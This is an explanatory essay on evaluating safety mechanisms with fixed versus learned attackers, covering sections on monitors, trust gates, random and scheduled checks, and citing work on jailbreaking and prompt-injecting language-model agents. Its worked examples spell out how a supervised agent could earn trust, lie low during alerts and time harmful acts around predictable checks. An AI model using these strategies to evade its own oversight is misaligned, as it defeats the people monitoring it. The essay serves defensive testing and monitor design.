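# Fixed and adaptive attackers in tests of safety mechanisms

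## Safety mechanisms, attackers and the two meanings of "adaptive"

A safety mechanism is a component that exists to prevent or limit harm from a system or its users. Examples include a monitor that reads an AI agent's actions, a filter on its output, a trust score that rises with good conduct, a rate limit, and an override that takes over from a failing controller. Engineers test such mechanisms by attacking them, and the easiest attack is a script, such as a list of known bad inputs or a harmful action repeated at regular intervals. If the mechanism survives the script, the tester has learned only how much harm that one attack does. Other attacks could do much more, as the arithmetic in an invented example shows.

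Suppose a gate handles one request from a software agent per time step. It lets a harmful request through only if the agent has sent enough harmless requests in a row just before it. After any harmful request, blocked or not, the count restarts and the gate picks a new required number at random, which is 9 with probability 0.1 and 99 with probability 0.9. Each harmful request that gets through does one unit of harm.

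A script that sends a harmful request at every hundredth step always succeeds and does 0.01 units of harm per step. A script that does so at every tenth step succeeds one time in ten, so it also does 0.01 units per step. An attacker who can see the length the gate has picked, and waits out every run, needs an average of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 91 steps per success and does about 0.011 units per step. The attacker can do more harm by sending a harmful request immediately whenever the length is 99. The gate blocks that request, which uses up one step, and then picks a new length. On average, the attacker sends nine of these blocked requests before the gate picks a 9, then sends nine harmless requests and a harmful one that succeeds. Each success therefore takes an average of 19 steps, and the attacker does about 0.053 units of harm per step, roughly five times as much as either script.

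### The parts of a test

Security researchers write down the conditions of a test as a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing machine-learning defences, divides the threat model into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The guide requires a threat model because a safety claim that doesn't specify the attacker often can't be disproved by any experiment.

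The attacker may be a person, a program, or the system that the mechanism supervises. Its success depends on both what it knows about the design beforehand and what it can observe during the attack. For example, an attacker that knows every rule of the gate but cannot see the picked length can do no better than 0.01. Seeing that length improves its best result by a factor of five.

The attack budget is how much the attacker may use of a resource such as actions, time or energy. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who jams the link between a controller and a simulated machine, such as a pendulum that the controller must hold upright. It counts the clock ticks that the attacker jams, which is proportional to the energy the jammer uses if its power is constant.

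The search budget is what the tester may use to find the attack, such as training steps, queries or human hours. It can be much larger than the attack budget. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, note that GCG, a standard automated method for finding text that gets past a language model's safeguards, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a suffix of 20 tokens (word fragments). They argue that testers should not limit the search, because a test with a weak search measures the tester's effort rather than the defence. They make an exception for defences that would take an attacker more computation than current technology can deliver, which does not cover a defence that can be broken with a few days on rented processors.

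When the attacker has to search on the live system, every search query also counts against the attack budget. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) deals with attackers who see only a classifier's final label and must send it repeated trial queries. Some defences watch for streams of similar queries, so each trial can expose the attacker.

The harm rate is the average harm per time step that gets past the mechanism. Published tests often report other measures, which a reader has to convert. Haroon and colleagues report seconds of jamming per crash, which measures the attacker's effort per unit of harm. *PoolFlip* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) reports a reward after deductions for the player's actions. In its simulated game, an attacker and a defender keep taking a resource, such as a server, from each other. A player gains 1 for each time step they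 hold the resource, loses 1 for each check on who holds it, and loses 2 for each attempt to seize it. An attacker who seizes the server ten times, makes no checks and holds it for 60 of 100 steps earns 60 − 20 = 40. If each step of the attacker's control does one unit of harm, the harm rate is 60/100 = 0.6, because the deductions don't affect it.

The best possible attack is the most harmful one that the attack budget and the attacker's knowledge allow. We can find it for the invented gate with a few lines of arithmetic, but nobody knows it for most real mechanisms. Any attack a tester runs on those mechanisms gives only a lower bound on the harm the best attack would do.

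### Adapted to the design, or responsive during the attack

Attacks differ first in whether they are written by hand or learned. A fixed attack follows rules that someone wrote before the test and that training does not change. It may be a periodic attack, which runs on a clock and ignores what the mechanism does, or a state-machine attack, which switches between a few modes, such as waiting and striking, depending on what it observes. A learned attack is produced by training or automated search against the mechanism under test.

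The usual method of training is reinforcement learning. At each time step, a program receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a number called the reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is its policy, usually a neural network that starts out acting roughly at random. The training procedure runs many episodes and adjusts the network so that actions that led to more total reward become more likely. For the gate, the observation would be the picked length and the number of harmless requests since the last harmful one, the actions would be "harmless" and "harmful", and the reward would be 1 for each harmful request that got through. Training might find the throwaway request by accident and then reinforce it. It might also settle on patient waiting, because reinforcement learning does not guarantee that the final policy is the best one.

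Researchers use "adaptive", which is distinct from "learned", for two properties. An attack is adapted to the design if somebody built or trained it with the particular mechanism in mind. It is responsive during the attack if its next action depends on what it has observed. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues distinguish the two as "adapted" and "self-adaptive". Most authors use only one of the meanings. Nasr and colleagues mean an attacker who changes strategy to counter a defence's design, and so does *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). Cadet and colleagues mean an agent that changes its behaviour in response to what it observes, whether or not anyone designed it for that particular opponent.

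The properties are independent, so all four combinations occur:

| | Ignores what the mechanism does | Responsive during the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not adapted to the design | Try to seize the server at every fourth step, whoever defends it (the "Periodic" agent of Cadet and colleagues) | Try more often after losing the server, whoever defends it (their "Retaliating" agent) |
| Adapted to the design | Send the gate a harmful request at every hundredth step, because 99 is the longest run it can demand | Send the gate throwaway requests until it picks a 9, then wait and strike |

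All four attacks in the table are rules that a person can write in one line, so neither column is limited to learned attacks. The two on the right are state-machine attacks, which are fixed in the sense that training doesn't change them, but are still responsive. A test report that contrasts "fixed" with "adaptive" attackers therefore doesn't show whether training or responsiveness produced the result.

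Responding also reduces an attacker's reward, because the attacker has to check the server first. Cadet and colleagues played their hand-written agents against each other. When a check deducted half as much reward as a seizure, defenders that relied on checking lost reward because of the checks. When the deduction for a check was cut to a twentieth of that, the best hand-written defence was to check at every step and retake the server as soon as it was lost.

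Training can produce an attacker that follows a fixed schedule. Haroon and colleagues trained their jammer with access to the machine's full state, so it could wait for a good moment. Against a conventional controller that updates at every tick, on the pendulum and on a cart that balances a pole, it jammed without a break from the first tick of every episode. Anyone could have written that attack by hand. The same training method gave a different result against another controller on the same cart, one that chooses when to send its next update. In a typical episode, the jammer waited about a quarter of a second while the pole drifted, then jammed until the pole fell. "Learned" therefore describes how the tester found an attack, and the tester has to examine the attack's behaviour to tell whether it responds to anything.

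### Where the two meanings come from

The requirement that an attack be adapted to the design is the older of the two. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must remain secure even if the enemy obtains everything but the key. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later put it as "the enemy knows the system". By the same principle, someone testing a safety mechanism should give the attacker the thresholds, the update rules and the code, and withhold only what the operator could really keep hidden and change if it leaked. For the gate, that is the picked length, so an attacker who can read it in effect has the key.

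The use of "adaptive" to mean responsive comes from the theory of online algorithms, which must answer requests one at a time without seeing later ones. Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues (1994), in *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms*, set out the standard adversaries. The oblivious adversary knows the algorithm but must choose the whole sequence of requests in advance. An adaptive adversary chooses each request after seeing the answers to the earlier ones. The term "oblivious" can confuse readers of both literatures, because in work on machine-learning attacks it usually describes an attacker who does not know that the defence exists.

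Ben-David and colleagues point out that if the algorithm is deterministic, the adaptive adversary is no stronger than the oblivious one, because anyone who knows the algorithm can work out all its answers beforehand. If the algorithm is randomised, the gap can be large. Consider a computer with fast memory for K pages that must decide which page to drop when it needs another. No deterministic rule can guarantee fewer than K times as many page loads as a plan made with hindsight. Against an oblivious adversary, a randomised rule can reduce this factor to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which for K = 100 is about 5.2 instead of 100. This works because the adversary doesn't know how the random choices fell. Randomness gives no advantage against the strongest adaptive adversary, which sees the answers and also plans its own page loads with hindsight.

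The result about deterministic algorithms carries over to safety mechanisms. If the gate always demanded a run of 9, an attacker who sent a harmful request at every tenth step would do 0.1 units of harm per step, and watching the gate would not help them do more. More generally, if neither the mechanism nor its surroundings involve chance, and the attacker knows the design and the starting state, some schedule written in advance does as much harm as any responsive attack. Finding that schedule may still be hard. Outside the laboratory, some element of chance is nearly always present, such as sensor noise or the traffic of other users.

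In machine learning, testing defences with attacks adapted to their design became standard after repeated failures of defences for image classifiers. These attacks use adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the classifier gives the wrong label. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten published methods for detecting such images against attackers with no, partial and full knowledge of the detector. One detector, tested on handwritten digits, caught 98.5% of the altered images from an attacker unaware of it. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack at the classifier and detector together, it succeeded every time, and the images needed only about 10% more distortion. They eventually defeated all ten methods. They also found that the obvious choice of what to optimise when searching for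 adversarial examples often made a defence look much stronger than it was.

A year later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading conference, had just accepted. The usual attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image most increases the classifier's error. Seven of the nine defences owed their good results to a broken or useless gradient. Harmful images still existed, but the usual attacks could no longer find them. Using attacks designed to get around this, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. They assumed the attacker knew everything about the defence except the outcomes of random choices at test time, an assumption close to Kerckhoffs's principle.

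By 2020, researchers routinely tested their own defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, nevertheless got past thirteen defences whose inventors had tried to test them this way. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each must be carefully fitted to its target. This conclusion is in tension with the idea of training an attacker. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues sensibly propose that people still invent new kinds of moves against a defence, while a learning algorithm tunes and times them. A trained attacker can therefore adapt only within the list of actions that people have given it.

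The image-classifier problem is still unsolved. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) counts adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images, among the few defences that remain effective, but reports that it scales poorly to large models and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Language-model defences have since gone through much the same cycle, as Nasr and colleagues found with twelve of them.

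### Structural and timing-dependent weaknesses

Tests with both kinds of attacker are meant to distinguish mechanisms that leak regardless of what the attacker does from those that leak only at certain moments. Writers often call the first kind of leak "structural", but the word has no agreed definition. Haroon and colleagues use it for the way their attacker mirrors the defender's design, for the reason continuous jamming takes the fewest resources, and for a sparseness that they contrast with strategic timing. They also write of "timing structure" and "schedule structure", where structure is a property of the timing itself.

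Here, a weakness is structural if an attack that ignores the mechanism's state can do most of the harm that the best possible attack could do. It is timing-dependent if an attack must act at the right moments to do much harm. The gate that always demands a run of 9 has a structural weakness, since the attacker needs only a clock to exploit it. When the run length is random and visible, the weakness is timing-dependent, because the best schedule achieves only 0.01 of a possible 0.053 in harm.

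Both definitions depend on the attacker's budget and knowledge. If the attacker cannot see the picked length, the best possible attack on the random gate drops to 0.01, and a clock achieves all of that. The remaining weakness is then structural, even though the gate's rules are the same. Testers also have to state what threshold counts as "most". Because the best possible attack is usually unknown, they have to use the learned attack in its place, and the ratio between its harm rate and the fixed attack's is only as reliable as the learned attack's training.

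## What agreement or a gap between the attackers shows

Comparing a fixed attack with a learned one is a way to estimate a single fraction, S:

S = (harm rate of an attack that ignores the mechanism's state) / (harm rate of the best possible attack)

Both attacks must have the same budget. The best attacker could always choose an attack that ignores the mechanism's state (a blind attack), so S lies between 0 and 1. A weakness is structural when S is close to 1 and timing-dependent when S is close to 0. For the gate with a random, visible run length, S is 0.01/0.053, or about 0.19. If the best attack does no harm, S is undefined.

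### Why a measured S is often too high

A tester can measure the numerator of S by running a blind attack. For the denominator, the tester usually has to use the learned attack's harm rate, which is only a lower bound on the best possible attack's harm rate, so the measured S can be too large. If the learned attack does half the harm of the best possible one, the measured S is twice the true value. A mechanism with a true S of 0.4 would then measure 0.8, and a timing-dependent weakness would look structural.

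Researchers who study game-playing programs have the same problem. A program's exploitability is how badly it does against the opponent best able to beat it. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, note that finding this opponent requires working through the whole tree of possible play, which nobody can do for a large game. They train an opponent with reinforcement learning and search, and use its score instead. In small games, where they could calculate the exact exploitability, their estimate converged to it. Their method also learned to exploit an agent built like AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, but in a game of that size nobody can calculate how far the estimate falls below the true exploitability.

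*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies the idea to Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Trained opponents won about 1.0 units per round from a version of Solly trained for 10,000 steps, but only about 0.25 from versions with much more training. Solly may have become harder to exploit, or its remaining mistakes may have become harder for the training method to find, or both. *Beyond Reasoning* therefore treats the scores as a lower bound on how much an opponent could win.

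Figures from Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, illustrate how large the error can be. They tested simulated walking robots against attackers who falsify the robots' sensor readings within a small limit. A four-legged robot called Ant, trained with an existing method to resist such attacks, earned an average reward of 5,359 without an attack. A heuristic attack called RS cut this by 1,223, a learned attack called SA-RL cut it by 1,594, and a stronger learned attack called PA-AD cut it by 5,139. A tester who had only SA-RL would conclude that RS does 77% of the possible harm. Measured against PA-AD, the figure is 24%. Liu and colleagues don't present RS as a blind attack, so these ratios are only analogous to S, but the same error would affect S.

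PA-AD was not always the strongest attack either, since SA-RL did more damage against three of the four defences on a one-legged robot called Hopper. This is a good reason to train several attackers by different methods and use the strongest. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) does this to estimate how much a single agent could gain by deviating from a policy shared by a large group. It trains three deviating agents, each by a different method and with 50,000 practice runs, and takes the highest score. That score is still a lower bound on the possible gain, so the paper calls it "estimated exploitability".

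S can also be too low, because a tester who tries one arbitrary schedule may miss a much better one and so underestimate the numerator. A tester therefore needs a strong learned attack before calling a weakness structural, and a strong blind attack before calling it timing-dependent.

### The four possible outcomes

In the simplest comparison, an attack succeeds if its harm rate is above a limit the tester set in advance, and otherwise it fails. The table applies when the fixed attack is blind, because a successful state-machine attack would not show that timing is unimportant.

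| Fixed attack | Learned attack | Usual reading | What else could explain it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The weakness is structural | The learned attack found only part of the available harm, or the fixed attack had good timing built in |
| Fails | Succeeds | The weakness is timing-dependent | The tester picked a poor schedule, and a better blind attack would also succeed |
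| Succeeds | Fails | Training failed | The learned attacker had a smaller budget or fewer possible actions |
| Fails | Fails | The mechanism is robust | Both attackers are weak |

The jamming experiments of Haroon and colleagues contain cases close to the first three rows. They measured seconds of jamming per crash, so a lower number means a stronger attack. Against one of the controllers for the cart and pole, regular bursts of jamming needed 0.592 seconds per crash and the learned attacker needed 0.545. Both crashed the cart every time, and the near tie suggests a structural weakness. However, the learned attacker's result had a standard deviation of 0.188 seconds across three training runs, four times the difference between the attacks, so a better training run might have opened a clear gap.

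Against the conventional controller on the pendulum, the regular bursts caused a crash in only 3% of episodes, while the learned attacker caused one in every episode. The learned attacker jammed without a break from the first tick, which requires no observation. Haroon and colleagues also ran a hand-written version of that attack, and a single unbroken jam of 30 ticks caused a crash in at least 95% of episodes. The bursts failed because they were the wrong schedule, so the gap does not show a timing-dependent weakness, as the table's usual reading would suggest. With the unbroken jam at the top of the fraction, S would be close to 1.

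On a simulated drone, the fixed attack did better than the learned one against two controllers. The fixed attack's bursts needed 0.602 and 0.637 seconds of jamming per crash, while the learned attack needed 1.068 and 1.237. If harm per second of jamming stands in for the harm rate, the measured S is about 1.8 and 1.9. The true S can't exceed 1, so the learned attack must have fallen short of the best possible one. Haroon and colleagues attribute this to their reward, which encouraged constant jamming even when the drone was nearly level. They also note that the rhythm of the bursts happened to match the controller's updates, so the supposedly blind attack benefited from its timing. A ratio above 1 is a sign of failed training, but a badly trained attacker can also produce a ratio of 0.9, and then only checks on the training itself would reveal the problem.

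When both attacks fail, the tester has no successes to compare. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) tested AI agents that operate a web browser, using injected instructions meant to divert them from their task. Hand-written injections failed in all 140 attempts. An automated attacker, which kept the best suffix it had found so far and tried to improve it, failed in all 50 attempts on each of two models, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The paper is right to say that the simplest learner of this kind found nothing within the search budget, but it goes too far when it describes the result as a ceiling for such an attacker. Even if the 50 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to about 6%. That limit applies only to this attacker, and a better one could exceed it.

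### Two ways of checking one step in five

An invented example makes it possible to calculate S exactly. An actor can commit one harmful act per step, and each act that isn't blocked does one unit of harm. Two schemes each check 20% of steps. A check that falls on a harmful act blocks it and suspends the actor for the next 15 steps. Scheme T checks every fifth step, while Scheme R checks each step independently with probability 0.2.

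Suppose first that the actor attacks at every step. Under T, four acts succeed, a check blocks the fifth, and the actor is suspended for 15 steps before the pattern repeats. That is four units of harm in 20 steps, or 0.2 per step. Under R, four acts also succeed on average before a check blocks one, so the harm rate is again 0.2.

An attacker who knows T's timetable pauses at every fifth step and attacks at the other four, so no check catches this attacker, who does 0.8 units of harm per step on average.

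Under R, checks follow no timetable, and every harmful act succeeds with probability 0.8. Each act takes one step, plus an average of 0.2 × 15 = 3 steps of suspension, so the harm rate is at most 0.8/(1 + 3) = 0.2. Waiting doesn't help, because past checks don't help predict the next one and every idle step lowers the harm rate. If the blind attacker attacks at every step, S is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for T and 0.2/0.2 = 1 for R.

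| Attack | Harm per step under T | Harm per step under R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack at every step | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Four steps on, one off, with the pause on T's check | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Four steps on, one off, with the pause on another step | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Four steps on, one off, averaged over the five starting points | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Best possible attack | 0.80 | 0.20 |

A tester who ran only the attack at every step would see no difference between the schemes, because the difference appears only when an attacker uses the timetable.

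A tester can accidentally give a blind attack knowledge of timing, as the rows for "four steps on, one off" show. This schedule can start at five different points relative to T's checks. If the pause coincides with the check, the attacker gets 0.8. In the other four cases, a check catches the attacker, who then commits only three successful acts in each 20-step cycle, for a rate of 0.15. A tester who tries all five starting points and reports the best would calculate S as 0.8/0.8 = 1 and call the weakness structural. But choosing the starting point by its result uses the mechanism's state, namely where T is in its timetable. For an attacker who doesn't know this, the fair figure is the average, (0.8 + 4 × 0.15)/5 = 0.28, which gives an S of 0.35. Three steps on and two off has the highest average of all schedules that repeat every five steps, 0.30, which gives an S of about 0.38. The choice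 of blind schedule therefore changes S somewhat but doesn't change the diagnosis.

The aligned schedule never reacts to anything during the attack, but it isn't blind in the sense that S requires, because its author had to know when the checks would come. An attacker doesn't need that knowledge against the gate that always requires nine harmless requests. That gate restarts its count after every harmful request, so a clock with the right period synchronizes with it from any starting point.

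A learned attacker can make the opposite mistake and miss the timing altogether. Suppose the tester trains an attacker with no clock or memory. Every step looks the same to it, so it can learn only a probability p of attacking. Under T, it does an average of 4p units of harm in each five-step period and is caught by the check with probability p. It therefore completes an average of 1/p periods before a suspension and does four units of harm in 5/p + 15 steps. Its harm rate is 4p/(5 + 15p), which rises with p to a maximum of 0.2 at p = 1.

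Perfect training would thus teach this attacker to attack at every step. The tester would see both attackers achieve 0.2, calculate S as 1, and conclude that T has a structural weakness. More training can't correct the error, because the attacker lacks the information it needs, but giving it a memory would. An attacker that remembers its past steps and knows that checks come every fifth step, but not when they start, can attack until a check catches it and then count from there. Over 1,000 steps, the one suspension reduces the harm it can do from 800 units to 788.

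### From diagnosis to repair

The two schemes need different fixes. Under R, checking more often and punishing harder both work against every attacker. Under T, harder punishment has no effect on an attacker who avoids the checks, and more checks help only in proportion to the steps they cover.

| Change to the scheme | Best possible attack under T | Best possible attack under R |
| --- | --- | --- |
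| None | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Suspend for 30 steps instead of 15 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Check half of all steps | 0.50 | 0.06 |

For T, the middle row is wasted effort, and the bottom row means checking every second step, which still leaves a harm rate of 0.5. Keeping the original 20% of steps checked but choosing them at random turns T into R and lowers the harm rate to 0.2. Random checks on about 6% of steps would give the same harm rate of 0.5 as a timetable that covers half of them.

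A tester who relied on an attacker that attacks at every step would also misjudge the repair. When T checks every second step, an actor who has just served a 15-step suspension returns on a step that T checks, and the next suspension ends on a checked step too. This attacker's long-run harm rate drops from 0.2 to zero, so the repair looks like a complete success, but an attacker who knows the timetable still has a harm rate of 0.5.

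Random checks must be drawn independently, or the attacker can exploit any remaining pattern. Suppose a scheme places exactly one check at a random point in each block of five steps. It also checks 20% of steps, but an attacker who can see the checks happen can wait for the block's only check and then attack in every remaining step. On average two steps remain, so the attacker does 0.4 units of harm per step without any risk. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses an inspector who must spread a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods, against a potential violator who counts the inspections. The inspector's best plan is random, with probabilities that depend on how many periods and inspections remain. If the inspector can commit to that plan, the potential violator obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain.

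Random checks also need a penalty for getting caught. If a check only blocked the harmful act, attacking at every step would yield 0.8 under either scheme, S would be 1 for both, and randomising would achieve nothing. Lazear's *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* describes a similar trade-off in policing. If there are few police, announcing where they are is better, because then at least nobody speeds on those roads. If there are many police, or the fine is high compared with the benefit of speeding, keeping their locations secret makes drivers obey the law everywhere.

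Even well-designed random checks do not prevent all harm. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that in the simplest inspection game, any predictable choice by one side gives the other a reason to change its own. At equilibrium, both sides therefore randomise, and the person being inspected still breaks the rules some of the time.

A field experiment supports the idea that the unpredictability of checks can matter more than their number. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, studied a campaign against drunk driving in the Indian state of Rajasthan. Some police stations kept their checkpoint at the best location, and others rotated it among three. Rotating checkpoints reduced night accidents by 17% and night deaths by 25%, while fixed ones had no significant effect. Drivers had learned where the fixed checkpoints were. Rotation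 varied the place of the checks rather than their timing, but drivers evaded checks in predictable places much as people evade checks at predictable times.

More checks can make a mechanism less effective if the attacker learns from each one. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) describes audits of vendors who sold fish illegally in Chile, with mystery shoppers tracking what the vendors did. Audits were less effective when they followed a predictable schedule or were very frequent, because the vendors learned to use loopholes. R in the invented example can't have this problem, because its checks reveal nothing about later ones. A real mechanism's checks may reveal a good deal, such as what the inspector looks for.

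### Is a predictable timetable a structural fault?

T's regular timetable is a fault in its design, and one could object that this makes T's weakness as structural as any other. But S concerns who can exploit the fault and what would repair it. Under T, an attacker who doesn't know the timetable gets 0.2 or 0.3, and one who does gets 0.8. Under R, no attacker gets more than 0.2. A regulator who called both weaknesses "structural" would have no reason to expect randomising to fix one and leave the other unchanged.

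Air-quality monitoring in the United States is a practical example of people exploiting a known timetable. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites measure particles in the air on only one day in six, and publishes the calendar in advance. It chose a regular cycle partly to avoid the administrative cost of random days. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compares monitored and unmonitored days using satellite data from 2001 to 2013. Near these sites, the satellite detected 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days. The gap disappeared after a site closed. There was no gap at sites that measured every day, or at sites that mostly followed the same calendar but measured pollutants without a legal limit.

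The gap exceeded 7% when the previous month's pollution had been above the annual legal limit, and was close to zero when the air had been much cleaner than the law required. Local governments, which face penalties if their county fails, were 10% more likely to issue a public pollution warning on a monitored day. The timetable was available to everyone, but the people who used it seem to have been those with both a reason and the means to cut pollution for a day. Zou's 1.6% is not a value of S, because nobody knows how much fully coordinated evasion could have achieved.

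The same case casts some doubt on the claim that checking more often is the wrong way to fix a timetable. At sites that measured one day in three, Zou found a gap of less than 0.3%, which was not statistically significant. Zou suggested that doubling the frequency could be a practical remedy. This may be because cities can't stop and start as freely as the attacker in the invented example, so cutting pollution every third day is much harder for them than cutting it every sixth. But a 2025 report by the EPA's inspector general found that soot was 9% higher when sites on the one-in-three schedule were offline, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026).

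A timetable can be reasonable, too. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a regulator who inspects a firm whose quality changes over time. If the regulator mainly wants the firm to put in effort, the best inspections are random, with the same chance at every moment, because a firm that knows the date can tidy up just beforehand. If the regulator mainly wants to learn the firm's condition, scheduled inspections are better, since a random one may come when there is little new to learn. The paper's example is aircraft checks at set numbers of flight hours. Scheme T may therefore be the right choice for a monitor that looks for accidental failures, as long as nobody has a reason to act between checks.

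### S and the size of the harm

S is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how much harm a mechanism lets through. R has an S of 1 and allows at most 0.2 units of harm per step, while T has an S of 0.25 and allows up to 0.8. A test report that gives S without the two harm rates it is calculated from could make R look less safe than T, even though replacing T with R cuts the worst harm by three quarters. S is also 1 for a system with no checks, where anyone can do one unit of harm at every step, and for a version of R that checks 90% of steps, where nobody can exceed 0.007.

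## Designing the periodic and state-machine attacks

A periodic attack has four parameters. The period is the number of steps after which the schedule repeats. The active share is the fraction of each period that the attacker spends attacking, so a constant attack has an active share of 1. The phase is the step at which the first period begins, and the strength is the harm attempted in each active step. With a period of 20, an active share of 0.25, a phase of 3 and a strength of 1, the attacker attempts one unit of harm at each of steps 3 to 7, 23 to 27 and so on. The average harm attempted per step is the active share times the strength, here 0.25, and it must stay within the attack budget.

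### Sweeping the parameters

A sweep runs the attack with many combinations of these parameters and compares the harm rates. Testers can choose which periods to try based on how long the mechanism takes to grant trust, how long a penalty lasts, and how quickly the mechanism forgets.

A hypothetical gateway marks a software agent as trusted after 20 harmless steps in a row. In calm conditions, every harmful act by a trusted agent gets through and does one unit of harm. After each calm step, an alert has a 10% chance of starting. An alert lasts five steps and is followed by at least one calm step. During an alert, the gateway catches any harmful act by a trusted agent and withdraws the agent's trusted status. If an untrusted agent attempts a harmful act, in calm conditions or during an alert, the gateway blocks it and restarts the count of harmless steps. Calm spells last ten steps on average,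 so conditions are calm two thirds of the time.

Suppose the attacker cannot see the alerts and alternates a burst of n harmful steps with a rest period of 20 harmless ones. The rest period guarantees trust at the start of each burst. The i-th step of a burst succeeds only if conditions have been calm since the burst began, which has probability (2/3) × 0.9^(i−1). Adding these probabilities and dividing by the length of the full cycle gives a harm rate of (20/3)(1 − 0.9^n)/(20 + n).

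| Steps in the burst | Harm per step with a 20-step rest |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.109 |
| 10 | 0.145 |
| 15 | 0.151 |
| 30 | 0.128 |
| No rest at all | 0 in the long run |

The best burst is 15 steps long, and the all-out attack is the worst choice in the table. The length of the rest matters even more. With a rest of 19 steps, the attacker never regains trust after the first alert that catches it, so its long-run harm rate is zero. A coarse sweep that tried rests of 5, 10 and 15 steps would find no long-run harm and make the gateway look safe. Testers can begin with widely spaced values, such as periods of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, but should then add values on either side of every constant in the mechanism's rules.

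The phase makes no long-run difference here because alerts come at random. Against a timetable like Scheme T's, the tester should average over phases.

Picking the highest of many noisy results also exaggerates the harm. Suppose a tester tries 160 schedules that all have a true harm rate of 0.10, and measures each with a standard error of 0.01. The highest of the 160 measurements will be about 0.127 on average. The tester can remove this bias by rerunning the leading schedules with fresh random seeds and reporting only the new results.

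In *ReDS*, Akavipat, Al-Ameen and colleagues (2018) also found that an intermediate attack rate did the most harm. ReDS is a reputation system that protects the directories of peer-to-peer networks, in which computers find files by passing queries to one another. A malicious computer can answer such a query, called a lookup, with a false address. Under ReDS, each computer scores the others by how well earlier lookups through them went, and prefers those with high scores. The researchers simulated a network in which 20% of the computers were malicious and attacked a constant share of lookups, chosen at random. The failure rate peaked at 2.1% when they attacked 60% of lookups, because computers that attacked more often lost their reputation and therefore their traffic. When they attacked every lookup, about 1.5% of lookups failed, so a test of that attack alone would have understated the peak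 failure rate by more than a quarter.

The same simulations show why a sweep should include zero. When Kad, a different kind of network, ran without ReDS, 54% of lookups failed if the malicious computers attacked every lookup, but 80% failed if the attack rate was zero. Even at zero, the malicious computers kept recommending one another and so filled other computers' address lists, which they did less successfully when they also attacked lookups. The "attack rate" parameter therefore left out the more damaging part of the attack. If the zero setting does harm, the tester has swept the wrong parameter or only one of several.

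### A three-mode state machine

A state machine can exploit what the attacker observes. Suppose the attacker on the gateway can tell at the start of each step whether an alert is on, perhaps because the gateway responds more slowly. Three modes are enough:

| Mode | Action | When the attacker leaves the mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earn trust | Harmless acts | After 20 in a row: to "strike" if calm, to "lie low" if an alert is on |
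| Strike | One harmful act per step | To "lie low" when an alert begins; to "earn trust" if the gateway blocks an act |
| Lie low | Harmless acts | To "strike" when the alert ends |

The attacker earns trust once and never loses it. It attacks at every calm step, so its harm rate is 0.667, the maximum possible because no attack gets through during an alert. The best schedule with one burst and one rest achieves 0.151, or 23% of the maximum, so for this attacker the weakness depends largely on timing.

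The "earn trust" and "lie low" states involve the same harmless actions here, but they end on different signals. Merging them would make the attacker wait 20 steps after every five-step alert. In other systems the actions differ too. Earning trust may require useful work, while lying low may mean doing nothing.

If the attacker learns of alerts only when the gateway blocks an act, nothing triggers its "lie low" mode, but the other two modes still help. The attacker strikes until it is caught, averaging about 6.7 successes because an alert may already be on when it starts. It then spends 21 steps on the failed act and the recovery, so its harm rate is about 6.7/27.7, or 0.24. A tester should therefore record which signals the state machine reads and check that a real attacker could read them too.

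With a real signal, the transitions need thresholds. An attacker who infers alerts from response times might stop attacking after two slow responses and resume only after five fast ones. Different thresholds for entering and leaving a mode keep noise from switching the attacker back and forth. With a numerical trust score, the attacker starts attacking once the score rises above an upper threshold and stops when it falls below a lower one. The tester sweeps both thresholds, as with the period and the active share.

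### Fixed attacks as regression tests

Most fixed attacks need no training and run in seconds on a simulator. With the same random seeds, a fixed attack produces the same harm rate every time it is run against the same version of the mechanism. Fixed attacks are also easy to interpret. If a state machine gets through, an engineer can see which mode it was in and which rule took it there.

This makes fixed attacks useful as regression tests, which engineers rerun after every change to check that an old weakness has not returned. A learned attack also works if the tester freezes it. If the tester instead retrains it for each version, a different result could come from a change in the mechanism or from chance in the training.

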